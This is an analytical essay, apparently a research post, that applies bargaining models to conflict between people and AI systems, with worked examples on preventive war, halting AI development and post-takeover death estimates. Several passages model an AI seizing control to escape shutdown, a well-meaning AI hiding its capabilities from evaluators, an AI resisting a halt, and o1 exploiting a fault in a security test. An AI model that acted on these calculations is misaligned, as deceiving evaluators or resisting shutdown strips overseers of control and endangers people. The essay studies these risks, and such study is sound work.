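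People without property would be in danger much sooner. They would gain nothing from rising rents and would depend on governments or landowners for support. Their losses would not count as war under Goldstein's definition, since nobody would have used violence. But those losses could still lead to war, because people who can't afford food have little to lose by attacking a data centre. An AI system trying to prevent such attacks would have a selfish reason to leave them enough to live on, but only while they could still do serious damage.

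## Is the transition more dangerous than what follows?

People who own little and threaten nobody may be safe from attack, as Barnett argues, but people now own nearly everything and control the armies. To become safe in that way, they would first have to lose most of their power, and they might fight to keep it. This would be a preventive war, which a declining side starts before its rival grows stronger. Fearon notes that the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

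### Why a declining side may fight early

In the basic bargaining model, some peaceful deal is always better for both sides than war. A power shift can rule out that deal, because the side that becomes stronger will not keep it.

Suppose people and an AI side divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, war destroys 0.2 of the resources in each period and the winner keeps the rest. The AI side's chance of winning is 0.2 in the first period and 0.95 in the second.

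1. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in each period, or 1.28 in total.
2. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, which is everything there is.
3. In the second period the AI side could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from fighting, so it will not accept less. That leaves people with at most 0.24.
4. The best peaceful deal therefore gives people 1.24, and they do better by fighting now.

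This war is also bad for the AI side, which can expect only 0.32 from it. If the AI side could commit to leaving people 0.4 in the second period, people could get 1.4 in total and the AI side 0.6. But in that period the AI side could expect 0.76 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the commitment. This happens even though both sides agree exactly on the odds.

If the AI side's later chance of winning is only 0.7, it can expect 0.56 from fighting in the second period. People can then keep up to 0.44, for a total of 1.44, which is better than war. Peace is possible but not certain, because the AI side might bargain well enough to leave people only the 0.24 they could expect from fighting in the second period. Their total would then again be 1.24, and they would fight now if they foresaw it.

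Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

A longer future makes peace harder. With a third period and the same rise from 0.2 to 0.7, fighting at the start gives people 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, while the best peaceful deal gives them 1 + 0.44 + 0.44 = 1.88. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives a general condition for a single shift of this kind. If both sides care enough about the future, war follows when the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of resources that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that war destroys. In this example, any increase of more than 0.25 meets that condition.

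The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the AI side can make its largest concessions only while it is still weak. Suppose there are 20 periods and the AI side's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.2 to 0.95 after the first. People can then expect 12.8 from fighting at the start but at most 5.56 from peace. If the chance instead rises in equal steps over the first 12 periods, the AI side can give people nearly everything during those periods. The best peaceful deal is then worth about 13.3 to people, which is more than they can expect from fighting, so they have no need to fight.

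A preventive attack can be smaller than a full war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and a government could similarly bomb a data centre. The AI side might expect such an attack and strike first, although a side that is growing stronger usually does better by waiting. Individual AI systems can also expect to lose power, for example when they think their developers will replace them.

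Once the shift is over, the motive for preventive war disappears. In the second period of the example, any deal that gives people between 0.04 and 0.24 is better for both sides than fighting. The risk of war is therefore highest while people can still win, and it falls as the terms they can get worsen.

### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein expects three causes of war to be unusually strong between people and AI systems, including rapid power shifts and disagreement about who would win. Suppose the AI side believes it has a 0.6 chance of winning and war would destroy 0.2 of the resources. It will then demand at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the resources. If people believe the AI side's chance is only 0.3, they will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These demands add up to 1.04, more than the total available. With this level of destruction, a deal is impossible whenever the AI side's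 estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of that chance by more than 0.25.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from an AI's benchmark scores. The two sides have never fought before, and much of the fighting might be over computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons would do little to machines. AI systems might make decisions far faster than people, and their developers often can't explain how a system will pursue a goal.

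Two sides can be equally unsure who would win a war and still agree on the odds, so Goldstein needs a further reason for their estimates to differ. They may analyse the same evidence differently, or people may be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI systems as tools that can never act for themselves will put the chance of human victory close to 1 and see no reason to bargain.

The sides could narrow their disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons not to. Fearon describes how this contributed to the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have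 made winning harder. An AI system that had found a flaw in a military network would face the same difficulty, since proving the flaw existed would let people repair it.

But better information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In the two-period example, people fight if they know the AI side's later chance of winning will be 0.95, but may keep the peace if they wrongly expect it to be 0.7. More accurate measurements of AI capabilities could prevent a war caused by misjudging the AI side's strength, but they could also give people a reason to fight early by showing how much stronger the AI side will become.

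### How suddenly could AI systems gain power?

Goldstein expects large power shifts for three reasons. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, so a slightly larger system can do something its predecessor couldn't at all. AI systems also increasingly help build their successors, which could make each improvement come faster than the last. A fast shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies, strengthen itself or negotiate.

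There are reasons to expect rapid gains in AI capability, but military power may grow more slowly. An AI system that needs its own robots and chip factories to win a war might have to wait years for them, even if it became a far better planner overnight. The shift in military power could still be sudden if a jump in hacking ability let an AI system take over a large automated army.

### Fighting without agreed limits

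The third cause, missing focal points, affects how far a war would escalate. A focal point is an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies use focal points to limit their wars, by stopping at a river or a border, or by not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a game. The first number in each cell is people's payoff, and the second is the AI side's.

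| | AI side fights a total war | AI side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **People limit the war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint. But restraint makes sense for either side only if that side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. A familiar distinction, such as the one between soldiers and civilians, can create that confidence.

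Schelling thought such limits work best when both sides can respect and break them in equivalent ways. Goldstein argues that this symmetry would often be missing. People could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of human civilians, because any AI system might take part in the fighting. AI systems may also have no territory or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities.

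This seems too pessimistic about the transition. AI systems that still rely on particular power stations and chip factories have a reason to protect them, and people who use the same electricity also have a reason to protect the grid. Both sides could recognise a rule against attacking it.

The prospect of total war can also discourage either side from starting one. If war in the two-period example destroyed half of the resources instead of a fifth, people could expect only 0.8 from fighting now, while the best peaceful deal would give them about 1.5. A lack of focal points might therefore make war less likely but more destructive, provided both sides foresee how far it would escalate.

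### Bargains that change the balance of power

Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement makes one side stronger. Fearon and Powell give the example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground brought a military advantage. Goldstein expects similar disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. Whichever side concedes on the off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited improvement would shift some power to the AI system.

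Later work by Fearon, which Powell discusses, suggests that power can shift peacefully in small steps. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, they never fight. The rising state always asks for the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

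Peace fails if one concession abruptly raises one side's chance of winning a war. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction of the resources, the jump has to be fairly large, at least 0.25 if the fraction is 0.2. If removing the only off-switch would raise an AI system's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, people would have reason to fight to keep it. If each of ten data centres had its own switch and removing one raised the chance by 0.03, people might give them up one at a time.

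This result is peaceful but not reassuring, because people could lose all ten switches without it ever being worthwhile to fight. It also requires that the switches work separately. If the system could copy itself out of the first unprotected data centre, giving up one switch would be as dangerous as giving up all of them.

### Halting AI development

People may not need to fight to prevent a power shift if they can stop developing more capable AI. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition and keep the agreement they have. If they continue, they have to make a new agreement with an AI system that may be more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. They halt when they expect the new agreement to be worse for them.

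In a worked example, an AI system that cares moderately about people leaves them all the resources in the first period, for a payoff of about 0.95. By the second period, AI has made resources so much more productive that people would get the same payoff from a 0.3 share. Both sides could therefore gain if people continued the transition and received slightly more than that share. But a fully independent system with overwhelming bargaining power could leave people with a payoff of only about 0.13. People halt the transition because they can't rely on the system to give them more.

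Halting is wasteful here for the same reason that war is wasteful in the two-period case. Mohseni shows that if the AI system could commit in the first period to a share in the second, people would halt only when no later deal could make one side better off without hurting the other.

Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common, meaning cases where people halt although both sides could have gained by continuing. Mohseni varies the later system's independence and bargaining power and counts the combinations that lead to such halts.

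| Weight the AI system gives to people's payoff | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

A system that cares moderately about people gives them a better agreement in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The weights depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, so 0.998 is not a target for real systems. The more general result is that people can have good reason to stop even when the current system treats them very well.

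The model assumes that people can halt whenever they choose. In practice, every leading developer would have to stop, and an AI system that expected a halt might resist it. A failed attempt to halt could then start a preventive war.

### Why a well-meaning AI might hide its strength

People can halt in time only if they know how capable AI systems have become. Mohseni shows that a capable system may hide its abilities even if it means well.

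Suppose people gain 5 by continuing with a capable system that cares about them and lose 20 by continuing with one that doesn't. If 30% of capable systems are misaligned, continuing is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 on average. People therefore halt every system they know to be highly capable, including the 70% that care about them.

A capable system then gets nothing if it performs honestly in tests. Suppose that continuing to operate is worth 10 to it, that hiding its abilities reduces its payoff by 2, and that evaluators catch 30% of the systems that hide. Its expected payoff from hiding is 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. A well-meaning system has even more reason to hide, because it also values the good it could do for people. Since aligned and misaligned systems both hide, evaluators can't conclude that a system is weak because it did poorly on a test, or that it is misaligned because they caught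 it hiding.

People must also be willing to continue with systems that appear weak. If they value a truly weak system at 1, they will be willing as long as no more than about 36% of all systems are highly capable. Better detection would change the result in this example, because a system that cares only about continuing would stop hiding its capabilities if evaluators caught more than 80% of attempts.

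Mohseni's well-meaning system cares about what happens to people, but it doesn't mind deceiving them. If it also cared about honesty, or about leaving the decision to people, hiding would lower its payoff by much more than 2, and it might accept the halt. The result is a warning about one kind of alignment, in which a system wants good outcomes for people and trusts its own judgment about how to get them.

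Concealing a power shift could delay a war without making people safer. People who don't see the shift coming have no reason to start a preventive war, but they may find out about it only when they can no longer win one.

### A model in which conflict is the only outcome

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) looks at the threat of shutdown from the AI system's side. The system earns 1 in every time step in which it runs. Each step it faces a chance h that people will shut it down for good, and it values each step at a fraction v of the one before. It can keep cooperating, or pay a one-time cost C to seize control and never face shutdown again. The two choices are worth:

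- **Cooperation:** 1 / (1 − v(1 − h))
- **Confrontation:** v / (1 − v) − C

With v = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each step, cooperation is worth about 50 to the system and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is what the system loses by seizing control. The system gains by seizing control if C is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of earnings. For a less patient system with v = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown in each step, C would have to be less than about 3.7.

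These values then enter the paper's game, in which people either trust the system or try to shut it down first.

| | AI system cooperates | AI system fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust** | High for both | Very low for people; the AI system gets the value of confrontation |
| **People act first** | Moderate for people; 0 for the AI system | Low for both |

Trust and cooperation can last if confrontation is worth less to the AI system than cooperation. The paper concludes that conflict is the only equilibrium if confrontation is worth at least as much.

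This claim is right when the system strictly gains by fighting, as long as resisting a shutdown is no worse for it than accepting one. It is not quite right when fighting and keeping the peace are worth exactly the same to the system, because neither side could then gain by abandoning trust and cooperation. Peace would still be an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

The bleak result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. One is that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient system would need more than a 51% chance of success to gain from trying, even if the attempt caused it no other losses. Another is that the risk of shutdown stays the same however the system behaves. If good behaviour reduced that risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, the largest loss the system would accept to gain control would fall from 48.75 to about 8. With no risk of shutdown, the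 system would never fight, because avoiding shutdown is its only motive for fighting in the model.

The system also never grows stronger, so it has no reason to wait. Suppose instead that an attack carries no penalty and has a 20% chance of success now but a 95% chance after 20 steps. Attacking now is worth about 20 to the patient system, cooperating forever about 50, and cooperating for 20 steps before attacking about 80. People could then infer little from its good behaviour early in the transition about what it would do later.

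If the model allowed bargaining, the two sides could agree to lower the risk of shutdown in return for limits on the system, but that deal would raise the same problem of keeping promises.

A large advantage from surprise could prevent peace even when bargaining is possible. In Fearon's account, a deal must give each side at least as much as it expects to gain by striking first. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the value at stake, and the AI side wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first but 0.35 if people do. The AI side will then hold back only if its share is at least 0.55, while people will hold back only if the AI side's share is at most 0.45, so no division satisfies both.

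Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders greatly overestimated this advantage in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. Surprise attacks might be a bigger problem with AI systems, since a cyberattack can disable defences without visible mobilisation.

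### Conflicts that people might start

People might also attack AI systems for reasons unrelated to whether war would benefit humanity as a whole. Goldstein worries that AI systems will displace many workers and that leaders will then find it convenient to blame the systems, or even start a war against them as a diversion. Some scholars explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as an attempt to distract people from problems at home. AI systems would be a tempting scapegoat because they are not human and may really have caused some of the economic damage.

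Powell's model of domestic politics shows how a leader can gain from a war that is bad for the country. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. It can expect 64% of the original resources from fighting and could get as much as 84% from a peaceful deal. Its leader controls 80% of what the country has while in office, but only 20% after losing power. The leader has a 40% chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90% chance after a victory. The leader can therefore expect about 47% of the original resources from war, but only about 37% from the best peaceful deal.

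Such a leader could draw on Americans' negative views of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest chose a middle answer.

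An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed having them in their own communities. Majorities saw risks in AI, while fewer people saw benefits (see also ABC News's own report, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). A Politico poll found that most Americans also believe AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

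Disliking AI is very different from wanting to fight it. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were worried about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances. These surveys cover only one country, and none of them measures support for violence, but they suggest that political limits on AI are much more likely than a popular war against it. Attacking AI systems would also damage businesses and public services that rely on them, so a leader looking for a scapegoat would do less damage at home by choosing a distant enemy.

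Hostility could still raise the risk of war by making AI systems expect a higher chance of shutdown. In the confrontation model, if public anger doubled that chance from 1% to 2% per step, the largest loss the patient system would accept to seize control would rise from 48.75 to about 65. That anger is likely to matter most during the transition, when many people are losing their jobs but can still strike and elect a government that will close data centres.

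## Would AI systems that need nothing from people keep them alive?

Suppose the transition is over and AI systems run their own mines, power stations and factories, so they gain nothing from trade with people and have nothing to fear from them. Public anger would matter less, because people could no longer close a data centre. AI systems might still have reasons to spare people. Doing so would take very few resources, and they might care about people slightly or be curious about them. Other powerful agents might pay them to keep people alive. AI systems might also protect the weak because any AI system could become weak later.

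### The price of sparing people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that an AI system would give up very few resources by keeping people alive, which is close to Christiano's estimate. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the system's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take about a trillionth.

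Even if an AI system could keep people alive by giving up only a tiny share of its resources, it would still need a reason to do so. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). To keep people alive, an AI system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to a particular stranger, but he won't necessarily do it.

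Yudkowsky adds that the argument depends little on the size of the solar system. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A system could therefore keep people alive even if there were no other planets, but if it had no wish to, it would gain slightly more by taking the sunlight, however much it already had.

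This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people will be safe simply because space is large. How much AI systems would lose by keeping people alive still matters, because it determines how strong another motive for doing so has to be. The risk Soares raises, that people might build a rival AI, adds to that loss, but not by much once AI systems control all the chips and can watch everyone with little effort.

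### Would AI systems care a little?

Some horses survived the arrival of the car because people like horses. Soares uses this example in *But why would the AI kill us?* to argue that people would be safe with an AI system that enjoyed having them around. He adds that nobody knows how to build one.

In a comment on the post, Christiano replies that AI systems might keep people alive even if they cared about them very little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and thinks there are many ways a system could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that training on human writing might be one. Most people wouldn't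 let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and almost free, and AI systems might feel the same about people.

Soares thinks that making an AI system care about people even a tiny amount is almost as hard as aligning it completely, if the care has to last once the system is far more capable and has thought about its own goals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes part of the difficulty to the way preferences affect each other. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI system that valued people might still want to change them to suit its other preferences.

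An AI system's slight preference for "free people getting what they want" could also go wrong in many ways. The system might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

Most of the examples describe people living badly, so they are better evidence against a good future than against human survival. A simpler kind of care might also be easier to get right. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that AI systems might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such a system would not want to create people if none existed, but it would leave existing people alone. It would not need to know what makes a human life good, but it would need to recognise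 that taking people's sunlight violates their boundaries.

An AI system that cares slightly about people may still let them die, because caring slightly is different from being willing to give up a small share of its resources for them. The LessWrong essay estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. Suppose the system values human survival as much as one galaxy. If sparing people means giving up that billionth, it will let them die. If it could reach only 100 million galaxies, the same fraction would be a tenth of a galaxy, and it would spare them. People are therefore in more danger from such a system when it has more to gain by letting them die.

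Greenblatt's argument requires a different kind of care, in which the system gives up a small fraction of whatever it has, or refuses to kill for gain at all. People often care in this way, and few would wipe out an inhabited planet to acquire an empty galaxy. An AI system trained on human behaviour might learn the same restraint, but a system that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour people just because they were there first.

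### Would curiosity protect people?

An AI system might keep people alive to learn from them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI system, argues that a system about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and so should avoid destroying something it may later want. The system might be able to bring humanity back, but that could take more resources than preserving it, and the restored people would be less likely to trust the system.

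This is a sensible reason to keep some people, or information about them, but not necessarily to keep everyone. An AI system that kept 10,000 people for study would be keeping one in 800,000. Genomes, brain scans and a copy of the internet might be enough for it. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and research into minds is probably no exception. A curious system might also learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone. The value of waiting also falls over time, since a system that has studied people for a thousand years has less left to learn.

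### Could someone else pay for human survival?

An AI system that cared nothing for people might keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. In the simplest case, the system spreads through space and meets an alien civilisation that would be sorry to see humanity disappear. The aliens offer it energy or territory to keep people safe.

The AI system doesn't have to know that these aliens exist. Suppose keeping people alive takes a billionth of its resources. If it sees a 1% chance of meeting a buyer who would offer the equivalent of a millionth of those resources, the expected return is a hundred-millionth, or ten times what it uses to keep people alive.

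Other versions don't require a meeting. A civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have just defeated their makers, and reward the ones that spare their makers. An AI system that really had defeated people, but could not rule out being in such a simulation, would then have a reason to spare them. Christiano thinks people would willingly give up much more than a billionth of a universe to make this kind of offer.

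In acausal trade, two agents that can never communicate or exchange anything each work out how the other is likely to reason. Each helps the other only because it predicts that the other will do the same. For example, people in a distant part of the universe who had solved alignment might spend some of their resources on what our AI system wanted if they predicted that it would spare us in return.

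Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously but points out that buyers may have better uses for their money, and that the AI system has to find the reasoning convincing. A commenter on the post is more doubtful, arguing that the buyers would have to care about humanity in particular, since otherwise they could spend the same money creating a trillion happy beings elsewhere. The commenter puts the chance that an AI system would have even a slight motive to spare people, from payment or from its own preferences, at no more than 10 to 15%.

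A buyer might also accept copies of people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI system would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and the sale could take place after everyone had died. To protect living people, the payment would have to depend on their staying alive throughout. A buyer's willingness to pay for people's safety could also put them in more danger, because it leaves the buyer open to blackmail. Greenblatt mentions such threats as one reason an AI system might deliberately harm people.

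The prospect of a reward therefore seems too uncertain to rely on, but it is harder to dismiss than it sounds. If keeping people alive really takes only a billionth of an AI system's resources, a small chance of a fairly small reward is enough reason to do it, provided that the system is patient and reasons in this way.

### Would AI systems protect the weak?

Barnett argues that AI systems may protect weaker agents because newer systems will eventually overtake today's strongest ones too. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a system that spares people could show aliens, the owners of any simulation it is in, or its own later versions that it can be trusted. If it killed its makers as soon as they lost power, any partner that later fell behind would have reason to fear the same treatment.

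How much other AI systems would worry about one that killed people depends on whether they thought of people as similar to themselves. People who eat fish don't usually frighten their friends. AI systems could also agree to protect weaker AI systems but not people, much as Byrnes suggested they might agree to respect only each other's property. If sparing people took few resources, it would do little to prove that a system was trustworthy, since an untrustworthy one would do it too. But both kinds of system would then keep people alive for as long as there was someone whose trust they wanted.

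A norm also has to survive competition. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring variants leave people a share of their resources, and uncaring variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch some uncaring variants and take some of their resources. The uncaring variants spread whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the share that caring variants give up.

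Suppose caring variants leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors catch 40% of uncaring variants and take half of theirs. Uncaring variants then lose 20% on average, so caring variants grow faster. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, monitoring gets worse as uncaring variants spread. Once more than half the population is uncaring, the average loss falls below 10% and uncaring variants take over.

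The same model gives a more encouraging result for bare survival. If people needed only a billionth of the resources, an expected penalty just above a billionth would protect them. The dangerous period comes early, while people still occupy much of the available land and AI systems are competing for it.

### Why each system would rather another paid

Several AI systems might all want people to live and still fail to look after them. People's survival would be what economists call a public good: if one system gives people resources, every other system that cares about them benefits without giving up anything. Suppose two systems each value people's survival at 3, and either could ensure it by giving up resources worth 2. Each would do so if the other wouldn't, for a gain of 1, but would gain 3 if the other did it instead. If each waits for the other, people may get nothing.

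In Mohseni's version, a system gives to people only if every system that cares more about them has already given everything it has. Generous systems also grow more slowly. If two systems start with equal resources and double what they keep each period, but one gives away 10% before each doubling, that one will own only about 11% of their combined resources after 20 periods. Mohseni shows that even if one system is well aligned, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that only just matches their standard of living before AI if any other system with resources cares too little.

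This is less of a problem when people need only a billionth, because a single generous system could provide that for a very long time. But people also need every other system not to destroy their surroundings. A caring system could supply all their food and still fail to save them if a competitor boiled the oceans to cool its factories. To prevent that, it would have to stop the competitor by force or agreement.

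### How much care is enough?

Mohseni calculates how much an AI system has to care about people for them to be as well off as they were before AI. The calculation uses the trade model with two new quantities, and now assumes that the system is fully independent and people can't harm it. Capability, κ (kappa), is how much the system produces from each unit of resources. Alignment, α (alpha), is the weight it gives to people's payoff, and it gives the remaining 1 − α to its own output. People need a share x_h to match their old payoff of about 0.632.

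1. If the system leaves people x_h, it loses κx_h of output. It counts this as a loss of (1 − α)κx_h.
2. People gain 0.632 compared with getting nothing. The system counts this as a gain of α × 0.632.
3. Leaving them this share is worthwhile only if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means that α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632).

This is the least care that could be enough. A system with all the bargaining power would have to care more, because it would choose the share it liked best. It would stop giving as soon as it valued keeping the next unit of resources more than the benefit to people of giving it away.

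| Capability κ | Share people need, x_h | Least α that could be enough | α needed if the AI system has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The first two rows show that a more capable system has to care more about people to keep them alive, because it could do more with the resources it leaves them. In the third row, economic growth lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources, so they need only a tenth of the resources, which exactly cancels the tenfold rise in capability.

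The exact values depend on the choice of units, as with Mohseni's other weights, so the direction of change is more meaningful. Mohseni expects people's needs to stop falling at some point, since people will always require some land, food and energy. If they do, and the system's use for resources grows without limit, the required care approaches 1, or perfect alignment.

The result is very different if a system's goal can be fully satisfied. Suppose a system gains nothing from having more than 70% of the resources. It can then leave people the 20% they need without setting back its goal, so any care for people above zero is enough for it to keep them alive. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems have insatiable goals.

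Mohseni's formula also helps to explain why Greenblatt can be hopeful about very small amounts of care, since survival requires far less than x_h. As a rough illustration, suppose people need only a billionth of the resources and the benefit to them is still 0.632. At κ = 100, a weight of about one in six million would be enough. At κ = 1 billion, the weight would have to be 0.61. Slight care protects people only if the system's use for resources doesn't grow faster than the share people need to survive falls. The same difficulty arises with the four galaxies.

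### Why might AI goals be insatiable?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect at least some AI systems to want everything they can get. If an AI system escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies also want systems that solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence.

Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a 2024 security test, it had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the text.

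This shows persistence, which does not require an insatiable goal. The task had a clear end, and a company could sell a system that worked tirelessly on each task and wanted nothing once it finished. Yudkowsky's other arguments are harder to answer. A system with a hundred goals would keep seeking energy if just one of them could always use a little more, and a lazy system might save itself effort by building a successor that was not lazy. If there are many AI systems, even a few insatiable ones could use up the resources the others left.

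But if a system has a hundred goals, one of them could be to keep people alive. Whether people survived would then depend on how the system weighed that goal against a goal it could never fully satisfy.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt has tried to combine these considerations into an estimate of what would happen if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. The estimate does not cover how likely such a takeover is. Greenblatt calls the notes containing it low-effort and very speculative, so the numbers are best read as one person's judgement.

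| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Killing during the takeover | 5%, if industrial growth does not kill everyone | About 25% die on average |
| A deliberate wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% die on average |

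The last row follows from a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that some survive, in which case about 35% die on average. That gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

Greenblatt's figure for industrial growth depends mainly on the reasons AI systems might have for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. It might not be enough if a system was so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, if several systems were racing each other, or if a system never acted on such a minor motive. These figures give about a 70% chance that AI systems have a slight motive and that it keeps people alive. Greenblatt then raises this a little because some systems might care a lot about people, and others might not want rapid growth.

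The 85% estimate has the weakest support. If it were 15%, the top of the doubtful reader's range, the chance that slight care exists and works would drop from about 70% to 12%. Current research doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

An AI system's caring slightly about people would do less to prevent deaths during the takeover than after it, because killing people might improve the system's chance of success by much more than a billionth. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

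John Clark Levin (2026) expects an outcome closer to one of the extremes. Levin's overall forecast for superintelligence, which includes futures with no takeover, is:

- **63%:** it kills fewer than 1% of people.
- **8%:** it kills between 1% and 99%.
- **29%:** it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny fraction alive under conditions like those in a zoo.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, so the AI system would either lose or have to remove the threat completely. Greenblatt's scenario, in which people go into shelters while industry transforms the planet, could only happen if people were already almost powerless.

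Levin also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from a massacre until it collapses. Levin compares the possible outcomes to those of airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all crash together, while people live on every continent and some could survive a disaster that killed most others. RAND's study found that even nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But the argument about resistance is good, and it applies most strongly during the transition, when people still have the means to fight.

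Levin says the forecast implies that about 89% of people would die on average if AI systems took over. That figure, (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37, follows if a takeover happens in exactly the 37% of cases where more than 1% of people die, and if about half of people die in the middle group of cases. But a takeover might kill very few people. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points, where at most 1% of people die, were takeovers of that kind, the average would fall to about 70%.

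Levin's forecast also implies a much higher chance of extinction after a takeover than Greenblatt's 25%. If takeovers make up 37% of cases, everyone or nearly everyone dies in about 78% of them (0.29 / 0.37). If they make up 47%, the figure is about 62%. The comparison is not exact, because Levin's 29% includes futures in which a tiny fraction of people survive. Greenblatt's 50% is an average over very different futures, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely death toll. The two also disagree about the middle cases, which Levin thinks are rare.

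Levin also argues that when present AI systems defy people, they usually do so after slipping into a deluded or malicious persona. A powerful system in that state might kill everyone even if doing so left it much worse off. This weakens every argument that relies on the system weighing the billionth of its resources needed to spare people against a possible reward. It also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a system will take the Earth's sunlight because doing so leaves it slightly better off.

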